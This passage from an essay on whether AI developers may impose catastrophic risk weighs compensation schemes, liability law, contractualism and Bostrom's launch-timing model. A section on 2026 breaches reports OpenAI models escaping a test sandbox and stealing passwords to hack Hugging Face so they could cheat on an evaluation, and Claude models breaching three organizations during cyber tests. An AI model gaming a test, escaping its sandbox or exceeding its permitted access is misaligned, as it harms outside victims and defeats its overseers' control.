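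Nozick saw three policies for acts that might harm someone. Society could forbid the act, even if nobody ends up hurt. It could allow the act if whoever does it pays the people he actually harms. Or it could require him to pay everyone he endangers, harmed or not, much as employers pay higher wages for dangerous jobs. Nozick thought paying everyone was fairer than letting people freely impose ordinary risks on one another, but that working out and delivering the payments would be enormously expensive. He added that if everyone received a payment, they could pool the money to compensate those who were hurt. Pooling works for harms like broken arms, because most people escape injury and can pay the rest, but after an extinction nobody would be left to pay or be paid.

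Nozick also thought that payment could go the other way. If society forbids someone to do something that might harm others, it should compensate him for the disadvantage. For example, people who stop a man with epilepsy from driving should help pay for his taxis. An AI company could cite this principle to ask the public for payment for not building superintelligence, but Nozick had in mind people barred from an ordinary and important activity that everyone around them can still do. Hardly anyone builds superintelligence, and a company that may not build it can still sell other software.

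### Why payment after the event fails

Compensation after the event is the usual remedy for accidents, and deaths are the hardest to compensate. When a factory explosion kills a worker, the money goes to his family, which at least helps people he cared about. Extinction would also kill the families, judges and company directors, so a developer could promise compensation for it without ever having to pay.

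A catastrophe that left survivors could still ruin the company responsible. Regulators put a price on deaths using the value of a statistical life, which they derive from what people accept or pay for small changes in their risk of dying. If 10,000 workers each want an extra $1,000 a year to do a job that adds a one-in-10,000 annual chance of death, together they receive $10 million for one expected death, which is the value of a statistical life. At that figure, a company that caused 100 million deaths would owe $1,000 trillion. If it were worth $1 trillion, it could pay 0.1 per cent of that.

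After permanent disempowerment, people might be unable to get compensation even if they were alive to receive it and there was plenty of money. A claimant needs a court to hear the case and a state to enforce the judgment, and by then both might do only what the AI systems in charge allowed.

### The girl in Azerbaijan

Payment after a catastrophe is hopeless, so people would have to be paid either beforehand or if everything goes well. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, imagine a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of artificial intelligence but would bear her share of the risk from superintelligence. They argue that fairness therefore requires her to receive "some commensurate portion of the benefits if things turn out well."

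They generalize this into a Risk Compensation Principle. When someone's activity puts other people at risk, policymakers should consider arranging payment to those people for the risk itself, especially if nobody could fully compensate them for the actual harm, for example because the victim has died or the culprit lacks the money or insurance to pay.

Bostrom and colleagues call for "a reasonable degree" of compensation but don't say how large the girl's portion should be. They also warn that a badly designed version of the principle could discourage useful experiments and inventions, because charging for harms to outsiders while ignoring benefits to outsiders could produce worse incentives than ignoring both. For example, a vaccine maker that had to pay for every side effect, but earned nothing from the unvaccinated people it protects by slowing the disease, might stop making a vaccine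 that does far more good than harm. This is a reason to count the free benefits of AI as part of the girl's compensation, provided they reach her, since cheaper medicines do little for her if no pharmacy nearby sells them.

Sune Holm worries that a duty to pay for every slight risk would bring back the paralysis problem. This is less of a concern with superintelligence, because only a few companies are trying to build it and the risk isn't slight if their own staff are right.

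### What would everyone's share come to?

There are about 8.2 billion people. If developers paid each of them in advance for the risk of death at $10 million per statistical life, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would cost $10 a person, or $82 billion in all. The AI industry could afford that. A 1% chance would cost $100,000 a person, or $820 trillion, about seven times the roughly $120 trillion that the world economy produces in a year.

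Developers don't have that kind of money now, so they might promise to pay only if superintelligence turns out well. Let p be the chance of extinction, V the value of a statistical life and B the benefit each person receives if humanity survives. Each person's expected loss is pV and expected gain is (1 − p)B, so the gain matches the loss when B = pV/(1 − p). If p is 10% and V is $10 million, B must be about $1.11 million per person.

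| Chance of extinction | Payment to each person in advance | Total paid in advance | Compared with a year's world output | Payment to each person only if all goes well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | $10 | $82 billion | Less than a thousandth | $10 |
| 0.38%, the superforecasters' median | $38,000 | $312 trillion | 2.6 times | $38,100 |
| 1% | $100,000 | $820 trillion | Nearly 7 times | $101,000 |
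| 10% | $1 million | $8,200 trillion | 68 times | $1.11 million |

At $10 per person for a one-in-a-million risk, a company worth $1 trillion could compensate everyone in advance for a risk of about one in 82,000 if it gave away everything it owned. A developer who thinks the risk is one in a million could therefore show that he means it by sending everyone $10, but one who thinks it is one in ten could not pay in advance and could only promise a share of a future economy.

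That economy would have to be very large. Bostrom and colleagues consider giving everyone on Earth a guaranteed income of $40,000 a year, along with futuristic healthcare and entertainment, at a cost of 5% of world output. For the income alone to take 5% of output with today's population, the economy would have to be about 55 times its present size, which they point out is only about six doublings. Over the past century, output per person has doubled roughly every 35 years, a pace at which six doublings would take about two centuries. The economist Robin Hanson, whom they cite, thinks that after human-level machine intelligence the economy might double every year or even every month. If he is right, 28 years of the guaranteed income would cover the $1.11 million.

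Bostrom and colleagues think an enormous economy would weaken the usual objections to sharing, since a tiny fraction of it could give everyone an excellent life. An extremely rich state might do almost as much good by giving 0.1% of its output as by giving 10%, and the most important thing is that it gives something. This is a good argument that sharing would be cheap, but it doesn't show that 0.1% would be enough to compensate people for the risk, because that depends on how big the risk was.

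### Why the figures are unreliable

These calculations treat a 10% risk of death as 100,000 times as bad as a one-in-a-million risk, but people don't value danger that way. Someone who accepts $1,000 for a one-in-10,000 chance of dying may refuse $5 million for a one-in-two chance, and almost nobody would accept $10 million for certain death, because they wouldn't live to spend it. The true price of a large risk is therefore probably far higher than the calculations suggest, and for some people no amount would be enough. A figure based on what people would pay to avoid danger is too high instead, because a family with $50,000 can't pay $1 million to escape a 10% risk, however much they want to live.

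The workers whose wages supply these figures also chose their jobs, and people who take dangerous jobs are likely to mind danger less than others do. These workers could also expect their children to survive if they died at work. A parent who would take $1,000 for a small risk to his own life might want much more if the same accident would kill his family and everyone he knew.

Values of this kind are more dependable when governments use them for small reductions in risk. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley use ordinary cost-benefit analysis to argue that governments should spend much more on preventing nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, even if future generations don't matter. They put the average American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe over the next decade at about 1%, ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.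 At $10 million per life, a programme that cut every American's risk by one in a million would be worth about $3.4 billion. That sum is far more credible than $820 trillion because economists derived the $10 million value from choices about small risks.

People with less money accept less for a given risk, so economists usually place a lower value on their lives. Azerbaijan's income per person is about a twelfth of America's. If the value of a life fell in proportion, the girl would receive about $93,000 for a 10% risk instead of $1.11 million, though she stands to lose as much as an American child. Paying her less because money buys more in her village has some logic, but compensation should correct bargains in which families accept less because they are poor. Most governments use a single value for rich and poor citizens, and a worldwide scheme has the same reason to do so.

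### What the victims of the 2026 breaches were offered

Money can repair some of the harm AI causes. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI said the models were trying to cheat on a test of how well AI can exploit software flaws. According to Mint's *After rogue AI hack, Hugging Face CEO asks OpenAI for ‘radical transparency’*, they used a previously unknown flaw to escape from OpenAI's closed test environment, then used stolen passwords to look for the answers on Hugging Face's systems.

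Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, flew to San Francisco and asked OpenAI to publish the traces, which record each step the AI agents took, and to provide $100 million worth of computing power so that Hugging Face's users could build defences against such attacks. *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (Jacobs, 2026) contrasts these requests with a demand for cash or a lawsuit. *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 27 July that OpenAI had agreed to neither request.

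Delangue called the attack unprecedented, but some security researchers blamed a badly configured test, according to Jacobs. The difference affects who ought to pay, since a careless test is an ordinary fault. In late August OpenAI published a report on the attack. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had seen models escaping their test environment in late May and let the evaluation continue, which makes it hard to describe the breach as bad luck. By the end of September somebody had sued OpenAI over the attack, seeking an order to prevent further hacking and claiming that OpenAI is responsible for what its agents do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). OpenAI says the case has no merit.

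OpenAI's disclosure of the attack in July prompted Anthropic to review its own tests that month. It checked 141,006 test runs and found that its models had broken into the systems of three organizations. Hamit (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that one model took passwords and reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. Another uploaded a malicious software package that ran on 15 real computers. A third scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised a company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the system was real. Anthropic says the models were running without the filters and monitoring that normally guard against misuse.

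Anthropic notified two of the organizations on 27 July but had not managed to reach the third. Neither of the two had noticed the intrusion. Anthropic promised better monitoring and stricter checks on outside testers. It had run the tests with a partner, Irregular, but said it was "approaching the fixes as if the responsibility were ours alone." Hamit reports no offer of money, although a company could settle such claims privately. Responsibility was less clear in another case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave a Claude model internet access and the model took unauthorized actions online. A victim of that test might reasonably seek compensation from the developer, the British government or both.

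Despite these difficulties, someone could add up the damage in each case, and the victims survived to ask for compensation. It is discouraging that Hugging Face, a well-known company with a public grievance, had to ask for redress after the fact with no assurance of getting it. People with less influence would probably find it harder.

### Can the law make developers pay?

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposed in 2024 that courts should use lawsuits over smaller harms to charge developers for the risk of disasters too large to compensate. In addition to compensation for the harm that occurred, courts could award punitive damages when the same kind of failure could have caused a catastrophe that no insurer or company could cover. Suppose an AI system breaks into a hospital and does $1 million of damage, and the evidence suggests that one such break-in in a thousand would instead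 have caused a $10 trillion disaster. The expected uninsurable loss is $10 billion (10 trillion ÷ 1,000), so the court would add that to the $1 million. Developers who expected such judgments would have a reason to reduce the risk of catastrophe. Weil would also make developers liable without proof of carelessness and require them to carry insurance.

American law makes this difficult. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and in 2003 the Supreme Court said that few awards of ten or more times the victim's actual loss would be constitutional. The hospital's award would be 10,000 times its loss. In 2007 the Court ruled that juries may not use punitive damages to punish a company directly for harm to people outside the case, which would include nearly all the possible victims of a catastrophe. Legislatures could get around some of these limits, but judges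 would still have to estimate the probability of an event that has never happened, relying on expert witnesses whose estimates differ by a factor of ten or more. Larger awards also stop adding to deterrence once they exceed what the company is worth.

Weil's proposal depends on smaller failures coming first. If a system behaved well until it was powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, a court would have no chance to act beforehand. The proposal aims to make developers more careful, which would help the girl in Azerbaijan, but even if it worked, the money would go to the hospital and she would receive nothing.

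Governments have often protected dangerous industries from the full cost of accidents. The US Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, when insurers would cover only a small part of the damage a nuclear accident might cause and electricity companies were unwilling to build reactors without protection. Today the operator of a large reactor buys about $500 million of insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's reactors contribute to a common fund, which brings the total to about $16 billion. The industry owes nothing beyond that, though the act commits Congress to consider further help.

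In return for this cap, victims have access to the money even if the operator goes bankrupt, and after a serious accident the operator gives up many of its legal defences. The Supreme Court upheld the arrangement in 1978, partly because it considered this a reasonable substitute for the right to sue for more. But the cap is low compared with the damage the worst accidents cause. The owner of the Fukushima plant in Japan has paid out more than ¥10 trillion since the 2011 disaster, roughly four times the American fund, and needed government money to do it. Shared among everyone alive, the American fund's $16 billion would come to about $2 each.

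A cap like this for AI would shift part of the danger onto the public to encourage development, so it would need a strong case that the public wants that development. Cristian Trout has proposed a version that charges developers more fairly. The government would insure the risks that private insurers can't, set premiums according to the estimated danger each developer poses, and spend the money on safety research. Nobody could claim on the policy after an extinction, but developers who posed more danger would still pay more. People exposed to the risk might also prefer safety research to a payment, because the research could reduce the danger.

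The European Union is expanding liability for ordinary harm. Under a directive adopted in 2024, which covers products sold after 9 December 2026, people can claim for injuries from defective software, including AI, without proving that the maker was careless. The directive also stops member countries from capping the total a maker must pay for deaths and injuries from identical products. But companies like Hugging Face can't claim under it, and a bankrupt maker still can't pay.

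### What have developers promised?

Several AI companies have promised that everyone will benefit from advanced AI. OpenAI's 2018 charter committed it to use any influence it gained over the technology for the benefit of all. In 2019 it applied this commitment to its profits by capping its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with the rest going to the nonprofit that controlled the company. A restructuring in October 2025 removed the caps on investors' returns. In exchange, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company. It said it would initially commit $25 billion to health and to protection against AI's dangers.

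The foundation owns actual shares, so this is more than a promise. But the foundation decides how to use them, and nobody in Azerbaijan has a right to a payment. Divided among 8.2 billion people, $25 billion is about $3 each. If a life is valued at $10 million, $3 compensates a person for a risk of death of roughly one in three million. If the company were worth $1 trillion, the foundation's whole stake would cover a risk of around one in 315,000. Covering the risks that some AI researchers expect would take many thousands of times more money.

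Anthropic's promises are mostly about its purpose and its founders' generosity. It is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public good, the long-term benefit of humanity. OpenAI's business has the same legal form. In Delaware, where both are registered, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue directors for failing to strike that balance, so the people the company promises to benefit cannot sue on those grounds unless they hold such a stake. Dario Amodei wrote in January 2026 that Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. That is unusually generous, but the founders will choose who receives the money.

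Such promises are hard to enforce, even for someone rich. Elon Musk, an early backer of OpenAI, sued for $150 billion, claiming that the company had abandoned its nonprofit mission. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) mentions that a federal jury rejected the case because Musk had sued too late. That leaves open whether an earlier claim would have succeeded, but most of the people OpenAI means to benefit could not have brought one.

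Developers could make a binding promise to share their profits. "The Windfall Clause", a 2020 paper by Flynn, Dafoe and others, proposes a contract in which a company agrees in advance to give away a rising share of its profits if they ever reach a substantial fraction of world output. Signing costs little, because most companies will never earn that much. None of the leading developers appears to have signed such a contract.

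Even under a signed contract, payment would come due when the company was most powerful. A firm that controlled superintelligence and a large part of the world economy might be able to ignore a court or persuade a legislature to change the law. Outsiders would be safer if a trust held voting shares for them before anyone knew whether the technology would succeed.

### Would full payment make the risk permissible?

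Suppose the man who plays Russian roulette on a sleeping stranger leaves $2 million by the bed for the stranger to keep if he survives. This is the payment pV/(1 − p) gives for a one-in-six chance of death when V is $10 million. By the usual measure, the stranger loses nothing on average, but a bystander should still stop the man. If the man thinks the bargain is a good one, he can wake the stranger and offer it to him.

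A defender of payment could say that superintelligence, unlike roulette, serves a purpose. Payment seems to matter more when the activity is useful and the risk is small. A chemical plant that exposes a town's residents to a one-in-a-million risk and pays them $10 each has treated them better than one that pays nothing, and few people would call its conduct a crime. Payment can also help the plant meet Hansson's condition that a system of risks benefit everyone exposed to it, though it doesn't give the residents any say in how much risk the plant imposes next year.

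A city can force an owner to sell a house at the market price to make way for a railway line. A public body must first decide that the line is worth building, and courts can check both the decision and the price. A railway company that demolished the house without this process and sent the owner a cheque would be breaking the law. Even public bodies are not allowed to force someone to sell their life. If governments ever authorized a small risk from superintelligence, payment could be a fair condition of the permission, much as the market price is for the house. Without that authorization, even full payment would only make the risk less unfair, because the developer would still have decided for everyone else.

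## Do the expected benefits, or the plans of rivals, justify the risk?

Developers who have neither the public's permission nor the money to pay for the danger may still have good reasons to impose it. One possible reason is that advanced AI would bring benefits, above all in medicine, large enough to leave everyone exposed to the danger better off. Another is that rival companies would build the same technology anyway, so a company that stopped would protect nobody.

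### Can developers justify the risk to each person?

The first defence needs more than a gain for humanity on average, because the average can rise even when some people are badly harmed. Killing one healthy man for his organs, for example, might save five patients and so raise the average. Contractualism is a moral theory that rules out this reasoning. Suikkanen's *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* starts from the version T. M. Scanlon set out in 1998, on which a right act is one that people can justify to others on grounds those others could not reasonably reject. Contractualists compare individuals' complaints without adding them up. On this view, a million people who would each gain a dollar can't outweigh one person who would die, because none of the million has a complaint as serious as his.

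Developers could meet this standard if each person gained from AI. But a gamble that gives someone good prospects can still turn out terribly for her. Contractualists disagree about whether to judge an act by each person's prospects before anyone knows the outcome (the ex ante view) or by what actually happens to people (the ex post view).

Johann Frick defended the ex ante view in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), using a case about vaccines. A virus will kill a million children if they are left untreated. One vaccine would save them all but leave each child with a limp. The other would protect each child completely unless it failed, and each child has a one-in-a-thousand chance that it will fail and the virus will kill her. Frick thinks doctors may choose the second vaccine because it gives every child better prospects. An ex post contractualist objects that about a thousand children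 will die, and that a child who dies has a far stronger complaint than one who limps. Frick agrees that doctors should reject the second vaccine if they know in advance which thousand children it will fail, because those children would then face certain death.

The ex ante view seems to allow doctors to draw lots to pick one person in a million for a fatal experiment that would save many lives, since everyone might have better prospects with the lottery than without it. Frick replies that people must be able to justify each step when they take it, and nobody could justify the experiment to the person picked. The ex post view faces the paralysis problem, in that it seems to forbid driving. Some drivers will certainly kill people this year, and any victim has a stronger complaint than a person who has to take the bus. *The Luckless and the Doomed* (Holm 2018) considers how an ex post contractualist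 could best answer this problem and concludes that the view is still viable. Suikkanen would count both the harms people suffer and the risks they have to live under.

The dispute between ex ante and ex post contractualists matters less for extinction than for vaccines. A one-in-a-thousand risk to each of a million children makes it practically certain that some child will die. If superintelligence has a 10% chance of killing everyone, each person's risk is 10%, and so is the chance that anyone dies, because everyone dies together. An ex post contractualist who discounts a harm by the chance that anyone will suffer it therefore gets the same figure as an ex ante contractualist. But the doctors can tell the victims that about 999,000 children are healthy, whereas after an extinction nobody would have benefited.

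*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* defends a third view, objective ex ante contractualism, on which people should discount complaints by the objective risk instead of the risk given what they know. This view could make the developers' defence much harder to assess. If some undiscovered fact about AI already settles whether superintelligence is safe, the objective risk is close to 0% or 100%, and a developer's estimate of 10% reflects only his limited knowledge.

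The choice between the views also affects what people owe victims. In *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, Endörfer (2025) argues that this is a problem for the ex ante view. If the vaccine was a good bet for every child, it is hard to see what complaint the parents of a child for whom it failed still have.

### How much risk are extra years worth?

A simple model shows what the ex ante defence would require. Suppose a person has L years left without advanced AI and would have M years if it were built and went well. If p is the chance that it kills everyone immediately, building it gives her (1 − p) × M expected years, which is more than L if p is below 1 − L/M.

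Someone with 40 years left, who would have 60 if advanced AI went well, gains expected years of life from building it if the risk of dying from it is below 33%. That limit is well above the 10% that some insiders fear. An old person who would go from 8 years to 28 should accept any risk below 71%, but a child who would go from 75 to 95 should accept only a risk below 21%. All three would gain 20 years, but the child's limit is lowest because the child has the most years to lose.

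These limits assume that the medicine reaches everyone. If the woman with 40 years left has a 50% chance of getting it, her expected years if all goes well drop from 60 to 50, and her limit falls to 20%. For someone who can't get it at all, as might be true of the girl in Azerbaijan, M equals L and the limit is zero.

The formula also compares building superintelligence now with never building it, whereas many critics want developers to wait until they can show it is safe. Suppose the risk is 20% now and ten more years of safety research would cut it to 5%. The woman with 40 years left has 48 expected years if developers build now (0.8 × 60). If they wait, she lives through the ten years and then has a 95% chance of another 50, for a total of 57.5 expected years (10 + 0.95 × 50). The old person has 22.4 expected years if developers build now (0.8 × 28), but would die before a launch ten years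 from now.

| Years left without AI | Years left if AI goes well | Highest risk worth taking, compared with never building | Expected years, building now at 20% risk | Expected years, building in ten years at 5% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 28 | 71% | 22.4 | 8 |
| 40 | 60 | 33% | 48 | 57.5 |
| 75 | 95 | 21% | 76 | 90.75 |

For the child, building now is only one year better than never building, and waiting is much better than both. So taking the risk now might pass the formula's test and still be a bad choice, just as an operation may be better than no treatment but worse than waiting a month for a better surgeon.

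The table also shows a conflict between the old person and the child that expected gains can't settle. The old person loses 14.4 expected years if developers wait, and the child loses 14.75 if they build now. A contractualist who compares their complaints by size alone would find them almost equal. She might favour the old person because he has so little time left, or the child because the old person has already had a long life. It also matters that developers who wait only fail to save the old person, while developers who build now might kill the child.

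The model treats all years as equally valuable and ignores what people want for their families and for the world after them. It also ignores the chance of dying during the wait, which makes delay look too good. For example, under the model, the woman with 40 years left would get 50 expected years from waiting even if the risk stayed at 20% (10 + 0.8 × 50), two more than from building now.

### Bostrom's case for building soon

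Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts those deaths. His conclusion surprised many readers, because his earlier work had done much to make human extinction an academic subject. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette that Russell made in New Delhi, because the person facing the revolver is healthy, whereas about 170,000 people die every day and everyone now alive will eventually die. Bostrom instead compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation.

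He first asks whether to build superintelligence immediately or never. His test is the same as the one above, with a much larger M. He assumes that superintelligence would end ageing and keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year. People would then live about 1,400 more years on average. If they would otherwise have 40 years left, the limit on acceptable risk is 97% (1 − 40/1,400). If superintelligence would let them live only 60 more years, the limit falls back to 33%.

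His timing model assumes that the yearly death rate is m₀ today (1/40, or 2.5%) and drops to m₁ after a successful launch, while safety research reduces the danger from AI at a steady rate r. Each year of waiting makes the launch safer but exposes people to deaths that AI could have prevented. In the model, the best time to launch is when these two effects balance, which happens when the remaining risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

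In Bostrom's formula, the best time to launch depends heavily on the size of the benefit. In the earlier example, the risk falls steadily from 20% to 5% over ten years, or by about 13% of its current level each year. If success means 1,400 years of life, the best time to launch is after about two years, when the risk is still around 15%. If success means 60 years, the best time is after about ten years, when the risk is down to 5%. People who doubt that superintelligence would soon end ageing therefore have a strong reason to wait, even if they accept the rest of Bostrom's model.

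Under the model, launching can be the best choice even when the risk is very high. If the chance of killing everyone starts at 50% and falls by only 5% of its current level each year, the best time to launch is after about nine years, when the chance is still 32%. Slow safety research can be a reason to launch sooner, because waiting reduces the risk less. Bostrom finds that very fast research also favours an early launch, because the risk soon becomes small. The best launch date is latest when research moves at an intermediate pace or the initial risk is extremely high.

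Bostrom then makes the model more realistic by allowing for caution, since few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them on the spot, even with an extra $10,000 for winning. This makes the best delays longer, though not dramatically. They also get longer if people care less about years in the distant future, and shorter if life after superintelligence would be much better as well as longer.

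He thinks a delay would be most useful after developers have a system that could become superintelligent but before they deploy it widely. Researchers could then study the actual system instead of guessing from weaker ones, and use its abilities to help with safety. In many of his scenarios, the best pause lasts from a few months to a few years. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth." He adds that testing during the pause is useful only if the people in charge are willing to stop if the results are bad.

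### Who gets to choose the operation?

Bostrom's heart patient would decide about her own operation. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom "says not a word about consent", which he thinks should come from at least a solid majority of the world's population. He also doubts that Bostrom has described what people want. He expects that an ordinary person, asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 she would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, would find the question absurd rather than name even 1%. Neither he nor Bostrom has a survey to back up his view. Someone could answer that people are confused about what is good for them, but Häggström calls this paternalism and won't accept it at such odds.

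Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who work on AI safety. In the comments, Jan Kulveit made a similar point about the patient. A sum of life-years leaves out other things people care about. They want their children to be happy and the world to continue, and some want to live in a world they understand.

Other commenters attacked Bostrom's decision to count only people who are already alive, which makes human extinction no worse than the deaths of the eight billion people living now. One compared it to asking what somebody should do if he doesn't want to die and doesn't care whom he kills. Bostrom replied that he wouldn't endorse this view all things considered, but that it could be part of a better one. He also thinks governments act more as if they cared about their living citizens than about all possible future people. That is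 probably true of most budgets, but a government that neglects the distant future may still care whether humanity survives.

Caring about future people can greatly change the answer. In 2003 Bostrom himself argued that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised at how easily a risk of a few per cent, far below Bostrom's 97%, could be a rational gamble for humanity. Binder also found that selfish people who value their own survival should accept a risk higher than a few per cent, which is worrying if those deciding on a launch think mostly of themselves.

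Another problem with the life-years model is how it treats survivors. Bostrom counts only the chance that AI kills people, and he notes that the tolerable chance of a superintelligence with the wrong goals could be even higher, plausibly 100% on his assumptions, because it might not kill everyone. So if humanity were permanently disempowered but lived for centuries, the model would count that as a success. A commenter on LessWrong worried about a worse outcome, in which a few powerful people get AI to obey them and keep everyone else in inescapable servitude.

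Medicine may also be able to save lives without superintelligence, and several commenters asked why Bostrom hadn't given this more weight. He agreed that progress against ageing would be a good way to make a longer wait worthwhile, though he said it had been slow so far. In his models, a sharp fall in ordinary death rates makes the best pause longer, and much longer for people who care about the distant future. A developer who justifies the risk by pointing to people who are dying would have a better case if he could explain why less dangerous medical AI wouldn't help them.

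Bostrom's footnotes also allow the risk to be read as the share of people who die. Suppose a launch were certain to kill three people in ten, chosen at random, and would leave the rest with 60 years to live instead of 40. The average would rise from 40 years to 42, so the launch would pass the life-years test. But most people think it is wrong to kill some people to lengthen the lives of others, even if everyone had the same chance of being picked, and a chance that everyone dies isn't obviously easier to defend.

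Bostrom writes that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. It does show that delay also harms people, which critics of AI can overlook, and it makes an indefinite ban hard to defend to people who are dying. But it supports developers only if the benefits are as large as he assumes and are widely shared.

### Would rivals build it anyway?

A company could think the whole race to superintelligence is a mistake and still make the second defence, which is that its own part in the race does no harm. The relevant measure is added risk, which is the chance of catastrophe if the company takes part minus the chance if it doesn't. If the chance is 20% either way, the company's added risk is zero. If rivals alone would create a 20% risk and the company's presence lowers it to 18%, its added risk is minus two percentage points.

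"A rival would have imposed the same risk anyway" is a poor excuse on its own. A hired killer can't defend himself by pointing out that his client had a replacement ready. A developer has a much better defense if its involvement makes things safer. A kind man may take a job as a guard in a brutal prison because the prisoners would otherwise get a cruel guard, though he would have to leave if the job required him to be cruel too. The companies that take safety most seriously usually want to be judged like the kind guard.

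Anthropic cited competition when it changed its safety rules in February 2026. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, was a voluntary set of rules for handling catastrophic risks. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says the original committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The new version dropped that pledge. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

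Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one company paused AI development to work on safeguards while others went on without them, the least careful companies would set the pace. The careful one would also lose its ability to do safety research and to influence events. Anthropic admits that this situation "has not yet arisen", but thinks it is likely enough to prepare for.

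In the post announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. Governments had moved slowly and cared more about competitiveness. Some safeguards that the old policy would have called for later, such as protecting models from the most capable foreign intelligence services, might be impossible for one company. Anthropic could have defined those safeguards loosely enough to meet them easily, but it said this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

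Anthropic deserves credit for this candour, but admitting that a promise has become too hard to keep doesn't show that breaking it is safe. The old pledge was most valuable when safeguards fell behind and competitors didn't wait, and a promise to stop only when the developer would lose little by stopping gives much less protection.

The new policy keeps some conditions. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, it says it will delay its own until it can make a strong case that the danger is contained. It says it will also delay if every competitor that has or will soon have such a model has strong protections and its own are weaker. The July 2026 version still had an appendix with commitments of this kind. Bostrom thinks a pause in which the leader uses up its advantage on safety is one of the better kinds, but he observes that nobody knows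 who is ahead and that any lead is a matter of months. Anthropic might therefore never have the clear evidence that its first condition requires.

### Are the rivals' plans fixed?

Anthropic uses the term "marginal risk analysis" for the argument that its systems add relatively little danger, given the risks that other companies' AI "unavoidably" poses. The argument depends on those risks being unavoidable. Suppose three companies are racing, and each correctly believes that the other two would go on without it. Each can say that its added risk is close to zero, yet the three create the danger together, and it would disappear if they all stopped. So each company's small individual effect can't excuse them as a group, and each has a reason to find out whether the others would stop too.

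Coxon made a related criticism when he left Anthropic, calling the decision to join the race an arrogant gamble. The simplest version of the rivals defence leaves out that a new competitor can make the others hurry. In the example where the risk falls from 20% to 5% over ten years, launching today instead of in the second year raises the risk from about 15% to 20%. If a careful company's work cut the risk by two percentage points but its presence in the race brought the launch forward by those two years, it would make everyone less safe.

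On the other side, Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its first safety policy, and that its work helped shape early regulation. This is some evidence that a careful company can improve the others, though it comes from Anthropic itself. A company that can influence its rivals to adopt better safeguards might also be able to influence them to slow down.

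Amodei has since called for a joint slowdown. Early in 2026, Häggström had accused him of insisting that developers must push ahead, quoting the closing words of his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, "We have no time to lose." On 12 September, four days after Coxon announced his resignation, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for independent evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for other companies. Altman agreed that companies needed to pace the frontier and said OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, endorsed Amodei's view, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary.

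People who publicly supported a mutual slowdown have a weaker claim that their rivals' plans justify the risk. If Anthropic and OpenAI would each slow down provided the other did, neither can treat the other's plans as fixed. But agreeing in public is easy, and neither company has to slow down because of what its chief executive said. Meta's reluctance and the existence of companies outside the United States also give them some excuse for not slowing down.

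Governments could make an agreement binding. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes postponing superintelligence, potentially for decades, until there are proper safeguards. It concedes that the world would miss out on useful AI and that the agreement could create openings for authoritarian rule, though it judges that danger smaller than the one on the present course. Bostrom lists many ways a pause might backfire. Some countries might cheat, research might move into secret military programmes, and enforcement might push the world towards totalitarianism. Computer chips would also keep improving, so AI could make a dangerous leap when the pause ended.

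These are good reasons to design an agreement carefully, and perhaps to prefer a short pause late in development. They don't show that rivals would build superintelligence whatever anyone did. A company that relies on the defence should be able to say what it has done to make a joint slowdown possible. Anthropic's policy partly meets this standard. When the company relies on marginal risk to justify going ahead despite a high overall danger, it must report its efforts to warn the public and encourage regulation, and get approval from its board and a separate trust.

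### Less blame also means less credit

If a company discounts the harm it does because its rivals would cause some of it anyway, it must discount its benefits in the same way. It can claim only the benefit it adds, which is the benefit with the company minus the benefit without it.

The table uses the woman who has 40 years left and would have 60 if AI went well. It ignores any difference in timing.

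| What would happen without the company | Risk without it | Risk with it | Her expected years without it | Her expected years with it | What it adds for her |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody would build superintelligence | 0% | 20% | 40 | 48 | 8 years |
| Rivals would build it just as safely | 20% | 20% | 48 | 48 | Nothing |
| Rivals would build it less safely | 20% | 18% | 48 | 49.2 | 1.2 years |
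| Rivals would build it more carefully | 20% | 25% | 48 | 45 | A loss of 3 years |

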